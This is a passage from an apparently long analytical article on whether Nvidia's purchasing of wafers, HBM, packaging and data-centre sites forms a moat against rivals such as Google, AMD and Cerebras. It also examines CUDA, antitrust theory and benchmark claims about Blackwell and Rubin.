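Huang was more worried about the companies and governments downstream of Nvidia. "You can't create an industry without energy," he told Patel, and he complained about policies that limit its supply. Earlier he had called plumbers and electricians the hardest bottleneck. According to Fortune (2026), he told Carnegie Mellon graduates in May that AI gave America a chance to build again and that this was the time for electricians, plumbers and iron workers.

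Dylan Patel ranks the difficulties the other way round. He considers power stations and data centres simple compared with an EUV machine, because many more people know how to build them. A company that can't get a grid connection can also install gas turbines on its own site. He says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has built some in eight months.

Huang has said that a data centre in the United States takes about three years to build (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*). Estimates of construction time may count from different starting points. A builder can put up the shell quickly, but the project also needs land, permits, a substation and often a new high-voltage line. In a 2025 industry survey, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a generator to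 the grid.

These waits of two and a half years or more are about as long as the ones Huang dismissed for chip factories. He may have worried more about electricity because of the people he has to persuade. TSMC's managers can decide to build a factory when they believe a forecast, while a power line needs the agreement of utilities, regulators and sometimes angry neighbours, none of whom earns anything from selling Nvidia's racks.

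The supply of skilled workers may grow even more slowly. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice. Builders bring in electricians from other projects, but that moves the shortage elsewhere. Huang's rule that every bottleneck clears in two or three years seems to fail for skilled workers, the bottleneck he called the hardest.

In October, according to 张, he made a more specific forecast, telling BG2 that land, power, buildings and construction workers would be the biggest bottleneck in 2027. One of his interviewers, Clark Tang of the investment firm Altimeter, mentioned a market estimate that customers had announced demand for about 50 gigawatts of chips but only 35 to 40 gigawatts of sites would be ready for them.

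If those numbers are right, some customers will have money and orders but nowhere to plug the machines in. That isn't certain, because TSMC may not be able to deliver enough chips to meet announced demand. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 43 gigawatts for 2027 is close enough to the estimate for sites that either could be the limit. Huang also said in the same conversation that substrates and silicon photonics were in short supply.

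In March Huang told Stratechery that a gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building. Most of the rest goes on computing and networking equipment, which Nvidia sells. If a shortage of sites or transformers stops a gigawatt from being built, Nvidia and its competitors could therefore lose tens of billions of dollars in sales.

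Huang nonetheless argued on BG2 that scarce power would help Nvidia. A company that can't get more electricity will want the chips that produce the most per watt, and he thinks those are Nvidia's. This could raise Nvidia's market share, but it can't make up for all the sales lost at sites that never open. Any rival that overtook Nvidia on efficiency would also get the same benefit.

Nvidia has started to secure data center sites as it does memory and wafers. In September Huang said the company was tracking "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* announces a partnership with SB Energy, an energy developer, to reserve land, power and buildings "exclusively for NVIDIA AI factories". The company says it is applying the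 same discipline it used to secure its chip supply.

A rival that obtained wafers, memory and packaging might find that Nvidia had already reserved the data-centre space where a customer wanted to run the rival's chips. This is a smaller risk for Google and Amazon than for a start-up, because they build their own data centres.

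## Google, AMD and Cerebras: whether rivals can get the same parts

If Nvidia's orders work as a moat, its competitors should be getting fewer parts than they need for the chips they could sell. Nvidia is short of parts too, so a shortage at a rival isn't enough to prove this. The orders protect Nvidia only if shortages hold its rivals back more.

### Who used the parts in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM (the latter measured by value), but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which are used to make 3- and 5-nanometre processor chips. A company that needed more wafers that year could in principle have outbid a phone maker, but for packaging or HBM it would mostly have been bidding against other AI chip designers.

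No chip company publishes these figures, so Epoch AI estimates them from sales. It first estimates how many chips of each type a designer sold, often by dividing revenue by an average price. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds chips that were unfinished or in stock. It then multiplies by the amount of each part in a chip and allows for failures. For instance, a Blackwell B300 processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so if 2% of packages fail, making a million working processors takes about 294 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assigns those parts to the months when factories would have used them and divides by an estimate of the world's supply.

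The group's longer description of its method assumes a shorter delay between making a wafer and selling the chip, and gives slightly lower totals of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Both versions imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 logic wafers. The logic percentages differ mainly because the two versions compare that number with production in different months.

The table gives Epoch AI's shares for each company, from the longer account. Amazon's share of CoWoS is the total minus the other companies' shares. The last column gives TrendForce's separate estimate for HBM, which Epoch AI uses as a check.

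| Designer | CoWoS | HBM | HBM (TrendForce) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 58.5% | 69.3% | 68% |
| Google | about 13% | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 8.6% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% | 8% |

Nvidia also used 7.4% of advanced logic, while its three rivals used less than 3% combined. Epoch AI probably underestimates Google's and Amazon's shares slightly, because it has no figures for the unfinished chips and spare memory held by their manufacturing partners.

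Nvidia's share of the HBM market can grow while its rivals also buy more. From 2024 to 2025, Nvidia's HBM purchases nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, and its share of the market rose from 46% to 69%. Epoch AI's totals imply that the other three designers' purchases nearly doubled over the same period, from about $3.7 billion to $7.2 billion.

Purchases by buyers outside the four fell from about $6 billion to $3.5 billion, and much of the drop was due to American export rules. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before restrictions took effect at the end of December 2024, and could buy far less afterwards.

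Packaging fits the moat theory a little better. Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers doubled, from 187,000 to 377,000, while Google's rose 59%, from 51,000 to 81,000, and AMD's rose only 12%, from 49,000 to 55,000. But AMD seems to have been held back mainly by weak sales rather than a lack of packaging. Epoch AI notes that demand for AMD's MI325X processor was weaker than expected, and that export rules disrupted sales of another model. AMD's stock of finished products roughly doubled during 2025, to $2.2 billion, and reached $2.5 billion by March 2026. Those totals include other kinds of chips, and Epoch AI can only guess that about 40% of the stock was AI processors.

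The low share for logic is out of date. In 2025 Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers combined. N3 wafers have since run short, so a rival that solves its packaging problem can no longer count on finding spare ones.

### Baker's claim that Nvidia has locked up 70–80%

Around the start of September 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker gave a much higher estimate, saying on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z that Nvidia had locked up 70% to 80% of the world's key supply. According to 华尔街见闻, he included TSMC's wafers, ordinary memory, flash storage, lasers, capacitors and everything else needed to build a rack. His conclusion was much the same as the one Patel had put to Huang.

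Baker's and Epoch AI's figures could both be right, because Baker described future reservations while Epoch AI measures what companies used in a past year. For example, Nvidia could have used 59% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and reserved 75% of it for 2027. Baker also gave one range for a long list of parts, and the article doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

Read literally, though, his claim is too high for at least some of the list. Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips from all designers to use just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026, so Nvidia can't have had 70% of them. It also can't have 70% of all ordinary memory, because most of that goes into phones, PCs and other companies' servers.

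The claim makes more sense as a share of the parts that go into AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia accounted for 74% of the logic wafers, 77% of the HBM and 67% of the CoWoS that the four designers used in 2025, which is close to Baker's numbers. But this version of the claim adds little to the fact that Nvidia makes about three-quarters of the leading AI chips. Its share of parts would be about the same if every designer bought only enough for the chips it could sell.

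Other companies besides Nvidia also have a place in the queue for parts. *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来*, by 董, reports that a16z's partners said in another conversation that suppliers of key components were booked until 2028, and that a leading memory maker needed three years of production to fill its existing orders. The partners were launching a fund to invest in AI hardware, so they had an interest in describing a severe shortage. If their account is accurate, the wait is worst for newcomers, but Google has been in the queue for years.

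### Google, Broadcom and the TPUs for Anthropic

Google designs its TPUs with partners, chiefly the American chip company Broadcom, which turns the designs into something TSMC can manufacture and then supplies the chips. Google, Broadcom and Anthropic announced a large expansion on 6 April 2026, nine days before Patel published his interview with Huang. Anthropic (2026) said it had agreed to take several gigawatts of new TPU capacity from 2027, nearly all of it in the United States, and called this its most significant computing commitment so far.

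Broadcom said in a regulatory filing that it has a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs for Google, and a separate "Supply Assurance Agreement" to provide networking and other components for Google's AI racks up to 2031. Anthropic will get access through Broadcom to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. That adds to one gigawatt due in 2026 under an earlier deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. *Anthropic, Google, Broadcom strike 3.5GW TPU deal* (Çelebi, 2026) puts that earlier deal, from October 2025, at a million TPUs and "tens of billions of dollars".

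The companies did not disclose the price of the April agreements, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026). How much of the new capacity Anthropic uses will depend on its continued commercial success, Çelebi reports, so the 3.5 gigawatts is less firm than an ordinary purchase.

If TPUs need about as many 3-nanometre wafers per gigawatt as Dylan Patel calculated for Nvidia's Rubin systems, Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts would take some 190,000 wafers. That is 15% of the 3-nanometre wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC made in 2025. An order that large needs supply arranged well in advance. The assurance agreement commits Broadcom to Google, but it doesn't commit TSMC or the memory makers to Broadcom.

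Broadcom appears to have arranged much of the supply it needs. In March 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that he expected more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027 and that the company had secured the supply chain to deliver it. Broadcom also designs chips with OpenAI and other companies, so it can combine their forecasts when it asks TSMC for capacity, much as Nvidia does with its customers' plans.

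The deliveries so far support Tan. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's older H100s. Shipments grew by about 80% over two quarters, from Epoch AI's first-quarter estimate of about 441,000, while Nvidia's revenue grew by 42% over a similar period. Units and revenue are different measures, and the two companies' quarters don't quite match, but these figures show little sign of a severe parts shortage for TPUs.

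In November, Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 order for TPU 8i chips designed with Broadcom by about a million, or 20%, mainly the more expensive 8i Max. 财联社's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026) says Google also plans to take more of the 8t series, designed with the Taiwanese company MediaTek, but hasn't settled the details. Kuo thinks Google is adjusting the mix to prioritise developing its most advanced models while its supply chain is tight and its data centres are short of power.

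This may be the clearest reported case of a rival making fewer chips than planned, but it is weak evidence of Nvidia's moat. Even after the cut, Google would receive about four million 8i chips in 2027, more than the 3.2 million a year implied by Broadcom's total TPU shipments last quarter. Some of the missing million may be replaced by 8t chips. 网易科技's *郭明錤：谷歌将明年博通设计TPU出货量下调20%，计划增加联发科份额* (2026) attributes the cut to limits on both electricity and chip capacity, but does not say how much each contributed. Nvidia's orders for wafers and memory do not affect Google's electricity supply. In September, Google had described power as a growing constraint as it links more TPUs across its data centres, according to *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026).

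Competition among Google's own suppliers also accounts for part of the change. By June, Tan had acknowledged that Broadcom was losing some TPU work as Google spread it among more companies, the investment bank Macquarie reported in TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). According to 钛媒体's *博通 AVGO：追不上英伟达，反遭 “小弟” 围猎？*, Anthropic's order was also shifting from complete systems towards just the central chips. A smaller order for Broadcom can therefore mean that Google or Anthropic is buying the rest of the system elsewhere.

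EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported on 4 December that shortages of wafers, packaging, optical components and circuit boards were limiting Broadcom, and that wafers and packaging would stay tight through 2027 and 2028. Nvidia faces almost the same shortages. Broadcom had secured enough parts in March for $100 billion of sales, but by December that evidently wasn't enough for everything customers wanted.

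### "A unique instance, not a trend"

When Patel asked why Anthropic was buying so many TPUs if Nvidia's systems were better value, Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He said the growth of both TPUs and Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, was "100% Anthropic". In his account, Anthropic had needed billions of dollars from a supplier when Google and Amazon were ready to invest and Nvidia wasn't.

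If Huang is right, only one customer has seriously tried to do without Nvidia, so the company's supply moat has hardly been tested. Suppliers would then have little reason to build parts for its rivals.

Huang has a reasonable case that Trainium's growth depends on Anthropic. Amazon's production of the chips rose every quarter in 2025, from about 210,000 to 335,000, and it was building its largest Trainium cluster, Project Rainier, for Anthropic. His case is weaker for TPUs, because Google also trains and runs its own Gemini models on them. Google's use of packaging grew 59% in 2025, before most of Anthropic's million TPUs were due. If Kuo is right, Google now needs so many TPUs itself that it is choosing carefully which ones to make, so their growth doesn't depend on one outside customer.

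Anthropic still uses Nvidia's chips, too. In November 2025 it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia systems, as part of a deal in which Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic says it uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's processors, and matches each job to the chip that suits it best. Using several suppliers also reduces the damage when one falls behind, which matters to a company that can't get enough of any one chip.

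OpenAI is a harder case for Huang. Patel brought up its orders from AMD and the chip it was designing for itself, which he called Titan. Huang replied that OpenAI was still "vastly Nvidia", and that plenty of other companies had cancelled their own chips. OpenAI and Broadcom had announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy ten gigawatts of chips it designed by the end of 2029, nearly three times Anthropic's new TPU capacity.

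By late August 2026 the chip had impressed some observers. A headline in 华尔街见闻 credited OpenAI with designing, in nine months, a processor that surpassed Blackwell. Baker, who generally thinks it foolish to challenge Nvidia, called Jalapeno the first really competitive in-house AI chip he had seen. The article describes Jalapeno as Apple's, but he almost certainly meant OpenAI's chip. OpenAI will still need TSMC and the memory makers to turn the design into millions of packaged chips, so Broadcom's shortages affect OpenAI too.

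The two best-known independent AI developers each plan to use several gigawatts of other companies' chips, so it is hard to call one of them a unique instance. Huang may still be right that most of OpenAI's computing comes from Nvidia.

### AMD's orders from OpenAI

AMD sells the processors most similar to Nvidia's. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts of them over several years, with the first gigawatt due to start arriving in the second half of 2026. Meta ordered another six gigawatts in February 2026.

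To win this demand, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI's purchases and AMD's share price rise. Baker ranks such arrangements as the worst kind of chip deal and thinks the seller may lose money on them. But they help with supply, because AMD can now show TSMC and the memory makers orders for 12 gigawatts. Each customer also has a financial interest in AMD delivering.

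AMD's supply commitments are less clear than its sales. In March 2026, Samsung and AMD announced a memorandum of understanding on HBM4 for the MI455X, the main processor in these orders. A memorandum is weaker than a purchase contract, but Samsung had good reason to want another large customer after its earlier trouble selling HBM to Nvidia.

If AMD's systems need about as much memory per gigawatt as Dylan Patel estimated for Nvidia's, 12 gigawatts would take two million memory wafers. In 2025 AMD bought about 7% of the world's HBM, worth around $2.5 billion. At the end of March 2026 it had $752 million of raw materials in stock for all its products, compared with Nvidia's $3.8 billion two months earlier. Stock on hand is a poor guide to orders for later years, but AMD clearly started this expansion from a much smaller base.

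AMD reduced its exposure to the N3 shortage by using TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process for the main computing parts of the MI455X. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's latest TPUs use N3, so Nvidia's large N3 orders are less of an obstacle to AMD than to Google. AMD still needs some N3 wafers for other parts of the chip, and it competes with phone makers for 2-nanometre capacity.

Nvidia could hold AMD back most easily in HBM and packaging, where both companies depend on the same production lines. The best test will be whether AMD delivers the first gigawatt to OpenAI on time. A late delivery wouldn't by itself show that Nvidia had held AMD back, since a new processor in a new rack can be late for reasons unrelated to parts.

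### Cerebras, which avoids HBM and CoWoS

Cerebras makes almost a whole wafer into a single processor instead of cutting it into dozens. Its current chip covers more than 46,000 square millimetres, over 50 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. The chip has 44 gigabytes of memory in the same silicon as the processor, so it needs neither HBM nor a CoWoS package to connect them. But Nvidia's Rubin processor has more than six times as much memory beside it, and a large AI model has to run across several Cerebras wafers.

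Cerebras therefore avoids the two components for which Nvidia's share was highest in 2025, but it still depends on TSMC for all its wafers. When Cerebras went public in 2026, it warned investors that it buys nearly everything through individual purchase orders. Each order covers a set quantity at a set price, so once TSMC has delivered it, TSMC doesn't have to accept another or keep the price the same.

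This resembles Huang's account of his own dealings with TSMC, but it seems more precarious for Cerebras. Nvidia is one of TSMC's largest customers and Cerebras is a small one, so TSMC would lose more business by letting Nvidia down.

Cerebras also benefits from being small, because it needs only a small share of TSMC's wafers. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems through 2028. Each system draws about 23 kilowatts and contains one wafer, so the order would need at most about 33,000 good wafers over three years. Epoch AI's figures suggest that TSMC made nearly 2.2 million wafers in 2025 on the 5-nanometre family of processes that Cerebras uses, so the entire order would take about 1.5% of one year's output.

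A higher wafer price would also do Cerebras little harm. At Epoch AI's typical price of $17,500, 33,000 wafers cost about $580 million, while press reports valued the OpenAI deal at more than $10 billion. Doubling the wafer price would therefore add only about 6% of the deal's value to Cerebras's costs. The bigger risk is that TSMC might refuse to sell it wafers at any price, to keep a larger customer happy. That may be less likely as Nvidia moves from 5-nanometre Blackwell chips to N3, if the move frees capacity on the older lines.

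### When buying up an input harms competitors

Economists call the strategy Patel was hinting at "raising rivals' costs." In a 1983 paper of that name, Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a dominant company can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. The company gains as soon as its rivals have to charge more, so it doesn't have to lose money first or drive anyone out of business, as it would if it cut prices to ruin them.

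Suppose a dominant company and its smaller rivals sell similar systems for $100 each, which cost the dominant company $30 and the rivals $90. The dominant company then buys so much memory that memory prices jump, adding $4 to its cost per system and $10 to the rivals'. If the rivals raise their price to $110, the dominant company can do the same and make $76 on each system instead of $70. If its sales stay the same, the strategy raises its profit when the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does.

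Thomas Krattenmaker and Salop turned this into a legal test in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986). They first ask whether a purchase raises competitors' costs, which depends on how much supply remains and how easily other suppliers can expand. Then they ask whether the buyer gains the power to raise its prices, which it doesn't if enough unaffected competitors remain.

Their clearest example of harmful buying is the aluminium company Alcoa, which in the early 20th century paid power companies to promise not to sell electricity to other aluminium makers. Alcoa paid only to keep its rivals from getting the electricity. A manufacturer that orders two years of parts because deliveries are slow has a different purpose, although a rival may find the parts just as hard to get.

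Nvidia looks much more like the second company. Its inventory in July 2026 was worth about four months of production, so it was using most of what it bought, and it couldn't meet its customers' demand. Many of its commitments pay for new factories, which increases total supply, and its agreements with Lumentum and Coherent are nonexclusive. The largest known exception is the stock of about 700,000 H200 processors it held at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had permission. Making those processors used memory and packaging that another company might have wanted, but Nvidia gained nothing from keeping them in storage.

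Some of Nvidia's deals deserve more suspicion. The SB Energy partnership reserves sites exclusively for Nvidia's systems, and if such sites became scarce enough, this could affect a rival much as Alcoa did. The memory contracts are also hard to judge without seeing them. They are ordinary stocking if they only promise Nvidia future output, but not if they forbid a supplier to expand for Google.

A general shortage can raise rivals' costs without any strategy on Nvidia's part. Nvidia's high margin makes the shortage easier for it to bear than for a competitor trying to win customers with low prices. If memory adds $5 to the cost of every system, a company that sells a system for $100 and spends $25 to make it loses about 7% of its profit, while a rival that sells for $50 with the same costs loses 20%.

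American courts would make it difficult to punish Nvidia just for buying too much. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons*, a small sawmill accused a larger one of overpaying for alder logs to drive it out of business. The larger company bought about 65% of the logs sold in the region. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the smaller mill had to prove two things: that its rival paid so much for logs that it sold its lumber at a loss, and that the rival was likely to recover that loss later. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it is far from selling at a loss. Exclusive contracts fall under different rules, and European law gives authorities more freedom to act against a dominant company.

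Competition authorities have examined Nvidia several times, mostly as a seller. French officials searched its offices in 2023, and in 2024 the French authority raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies. The press reported in 2024 that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought rival chips. In 2025, China's regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia has also told investors that authorities in the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea have asked how it allocates its supply among customers.

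None of these inquiries is publicly known to have focused on Nvidia's purchases of wafers, memory or packaging. An authority that investigated those purchases could demand the contracts, which outside analysts cannot do, and see whether any supplier has promised to turn a rival away.

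## CUDA, yearly new chips and price: Huang's case for Nvidia's technology

A rival that gets all the parts it needs still has to persuade customers to buy its chips, which Huang thinks is the harder problem. He told Patel that Nvidia's systems give the best performance in the world for their total cost, "bar none". If so, most customers would choose Nvidia even if wafers and memory were plentiful, and its hold on suppliers would matter much less.

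Patel pointed out that Google and Anthropic trained Gemini and Claude, arguably two of the three best AI models, on TPUs. Huang first answered that Nvidia's processors are a different product because they also simulate molecules and fluids and search databases, so a cloud company can rent them to almost anyone. Patel replied that Nvidia was earning its $60 billion a quarter from AI, not from drug companies and quantum physics, so what mattered was which design suits AI best.

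### How a TPU and a GPU multiply matrices

Large AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Google designed the TPU around this operation. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, explain how the chip works. At its centre is a systolic array, a square grid of cells that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The chip loads some of the model's parameters into the cells and holds them there. Data enters from one edge, each cell passes its total to the next, and the result comes out of the far side without going through memory on the way. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, uses grids 256 cells wide and 256 tall, so each grid can do 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle.

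Nvidia's chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units, which have many small processors that run thousands of strands of a program at once. Since 2017 Nvidia has built matrix units into its data-centre GPUs, but these work on much smaller blocks of numbers than a TPU's do. Other parts of the chip schedule the strands and let them branch or fetch data from scattered places. AI researchers had told Patel that a TPU doesn't have to give up space for those other parts, because AI mostly repeats the same predictable multiplications.

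A large grid is efficient only when it is full. If a matrix is 128 numbers wide, the TPU pads it with zeros to 256, so half of the cells do useless work. This often happens in attention, the step in which a language model weighs each word against earlier ones. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that a common width of 128 limits Ironwood to half its peak speed in that step, and a width of 64, used by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, to a quarter. A GPU loses almost nothing because its blocks are small.

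Huang argues that researchers need the GPU because it will run any new algorithm they think of. He said better transistors now add only about 25% a year, so a tenfold gain has to come from a new way of doing the calculation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives his argument some support. Google's own researchers trained it on eight Nvidia GPUs when they introduced it in 2017.

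But programmers can adapt TPUs to new algorithms too. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is a good test because many of its layers replace ordinary attention with a newer method called Gated DeltaNet. Engineers got it running well on Ironwood by writing new low-level code for the chip. Ibarra and colleagues say optimising the model took hundreds of hours of engineering. Google or Anthropic can easily spare the engineers for that, but a start-up with only five may use a GPU to avoid the work.

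### CUDA and the buyers who can manage without it

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so programmers could use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. Huang has said adding CUDA to consumer graphics cards used up all of the company's gross profit for a time.

Huang gave Patel three reasons why a developer should build on CUDA first. It works with every common AI framework and has had years of testing, so when a program fails, the mistake is probably in the developer's own code. Nvidia also has several hundred million GPUs in use, and software written for one can run on many others. Every major cloud offers them, so a young company doesn't have to decide in advance where it will run its product.

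These advantages reinforce each other, since more machines attract more developers, whose software makes the machines more useful. Most of the several hundred million machines must be PCs with graphics cards, though, because Nvidia has sold far fewer data-centre processors. The PCs help students learn CUDA, but they can't run a model that needs a rack of 72 processors.

Patel objected that CUDA matters least to the customers who spend the most. Five large cloud companies provided about 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and they can write their own kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip as fast as possible. OpenAI's own kernel language, Triton, also works with chips from companies other than Nvidia. AI models are also getting good at writing kernels, because a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and runs faster.

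Huang replied that the cloud companies rent most of their Nvidia machines to outside customers, and that those customers want Nvidia. Patel suggested that they are largely OpenAI, Anthropic and other big developers that can also get other chips to work. Huang said this premise was wrong and wanted to come back to it, but he never gave figures for who rents the machines.

He had a better answer on kernels. He compared a GPU to a Formula 1 car, which many people could drive at 100 miles an hour but few could push to its limit. He said Nvidia assigns an "insane" number of engineers to AI labs, and their work often makes a model run 50% faster, or even two or three times as fast. For a lab with $10 billion of GPUs, doubling their speed is worth about as much as another $10 billion of GPUs.

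Huang named no lab, but gains of this size are believable. In *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Eassa reports that better software made one Blackwell system up to five times as fast at quick-response work within four months. AMD has had even larger gains, from a much worse start. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a website of benchmark results, records AMD's MI355X going from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 26 days. Software clearly matters a great deal, but AMD's engineers can improve it too.

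Dylan Patel thinks the so-called CUDA moat has little to do with CUDA. He told Sequoia Capital that the companies behind popular open models, such as DeepSeek and Kimi, choose their models' dimensions to fit Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's V3 suited Hopper, and V4 suits Blackwell and a Huawei chip. Such models run best on Nvidia, even for a business that has never written CUDA code. He said TPUs are amazing chips but terrible at running DeepSeek. He expects that if Google released good enough open models designed for TPUs, people would rent TPUs to run them.

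He also thinks the best chip for a large lab depends on its models. OpenAI's models might run badly on TPUs, while Anthropic and Google might make a terrible mistake if they trained theirs on GPUs. On this view, a lab that has designed its models around TPUs has as much reason to stay with them as OpenAI has to stay with Nvidia.

Amazon and Google are trying to make switching from Nvidia easier. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* attributes the CUDA moat more to millions of outside developers than to Nvidia's own engineers, and says that Amazon is publishing most of its Trainium software to attract developers. Google has built TorchTPU, which lets people use TPUs directly from PyTorch, the most popular tool for building AI models. It planned to publish the code in October 2026. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Google has also begun selling TPU systems to outside customers, who no longer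 have to rent them in Google's cloud.

### What "50 times Hopper" measured

As evidence for Nvidia's approach, Huang said that Blackwell is 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper, although its transistors are only about 75% better. He told Dwarkesh Patel that nobody believed him when he originally promised a 35-fold improvement, and that Dylan Patel then wrote an article saying he had been too modest.

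Both numbers appear in Eassa's post, but they measure different things. The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell processors, produced up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper, and its cost per token was up to 35 times lower. Dylan Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) write in *InferenceX v2* that Huang actually promised up to 30 times in 2024, but they did conclude that he had promised too little.

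The results come from SemiAnalysis's benchmark InferenceMAX, now called InferenceX, which repeatedly tests how fast and how cheaply different chips run open models. The model tested here was DeepSeek R1, a "mixture of experts", which contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how quickly each user gets an answer. A machine can serve many people slowly or a few people fast, a choice Dylan Patel and colleagues compare to a bus and a racing car. When each user received 40 tokens a second, Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper. At 116 tokens a second, it produced 65 times as many, partly because Hopper machines can serve very few people at that speed. A company running a slow, cheap chatbot would gain far less.

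Some of the improvement comes from using numbers with fewer bits. Blackwell can calculate with four-bit numbers, while Hopper needs at least eight bits. Using fewer bits means moving less data, but it may make the answers worse. The new rack's best result was 100 times Hopper's output per chip when Blackwell used four bits and Hopper used eight, and 65 times when both used eight.

If the transistors account for a factor of 1.75, everything else must supply a factor of about 29 to reach 50. Each Blackwell processor has two large dies where Hopper has one, and the rack connects 72 processors at a speed that Hopper servers offer among only eight. These connections help mixture-of-experts models, whose experts sit on different chips and constantly exchange data. Dylan Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens a second per user, each processor in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as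 much as a B200, a similar Blackwell processor in a server of eight. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had almost no advantage. So Huang was right that most of the gain did not come from transistors, though much of it depended on the network and number format as well as on CUDA.

Later tests on other models found smaller gains. The table includes figures from *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) and NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. Both used a version of the benchmark that *AgentX* introduced, based on the work of AI coding agents.

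| Model | Systems compared | Blackwell's gain over Hopper | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 rack and Hopper | up to 50 times per megawatt | Eassa |
| DeepSeek R1 | Blackwell racks and H100 | 9.7 to 65 times per dollar | Patel and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 rack and Hopper | up to 15 times per megawatt | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3.5 | B300 and H100 | 12 times per dollar | Quilici and colleagues |
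| MiniMax M2.5 | B200 and H100 | 4 to 8.2 times per dollar | SemiAnalysis |
| GLM-5 | B200 and H200 | up to 3.65 times per dollar | SemiAnalysis |
| Kimi K2.5 | B200 and H200 | 2.7 to 2.95 times per dollar | SemiAnalysis |

The last three rows compare Blackwell processors outside the 72-processor racks, and two of them use the H200, an improved Hopper chip. For GLM-5, SemiAnalysis attributes a factor of only about 1.2 to the new chip generation and the remaining factor of 2.4 to 3 to a four-bit version of the model.

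Nvidia's older chips may also look worse than they are. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, Hopper runs a new model slowly, largely because nobody has written well-tuned kernels for it. A customer who chose Hopper today would still get that slow performance, but the hardware isn't the only cause.

Every gain in the table is larger than the roughly twofold improvement that 25% a year would give over three years. The "50 times" result is real, but it applies to one model, running fast, on Nvidia's most tightly connected system.

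### A new system every year

Huang told Patel that customers can "bet the farm" on Nvidia because it releases a better system every year. Vera Rubin came in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. He said the cost of a token would fall about tenfold each year.

Early tests fell short of that pace. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that engineering samples of Rubin delivered about five times as much output per dollar as the GB200, which had been on the market for more than a year. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball expected the gap to widen as the software improved. NVIDIA later measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from Rubin as from the GB300 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro on agentic coding tasks at a demanding 160 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

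A yearly release schedule is hard on competitors because a chip takes years to design. Suppose a rival spends two years developing a processor with four times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's current one. If Nvidia triples its performance per dollar each year, its newest chip will by then be nine times as good as its current one, and the rival's will be less than half as good as Nvidia's.

Huang exaggerated when he said that Nvidia was the only company introducing new AI chips every year. Google and AMD have also done so since 2023. But a chip can be introduced long before it is delivered in large numbers. In February 2026, Dylan Patel and colleagues expected manufacturing delays to hold back mass production of AMD's first rack-scale system, so that customers wouldn't be using it until the second quarter of 2027.

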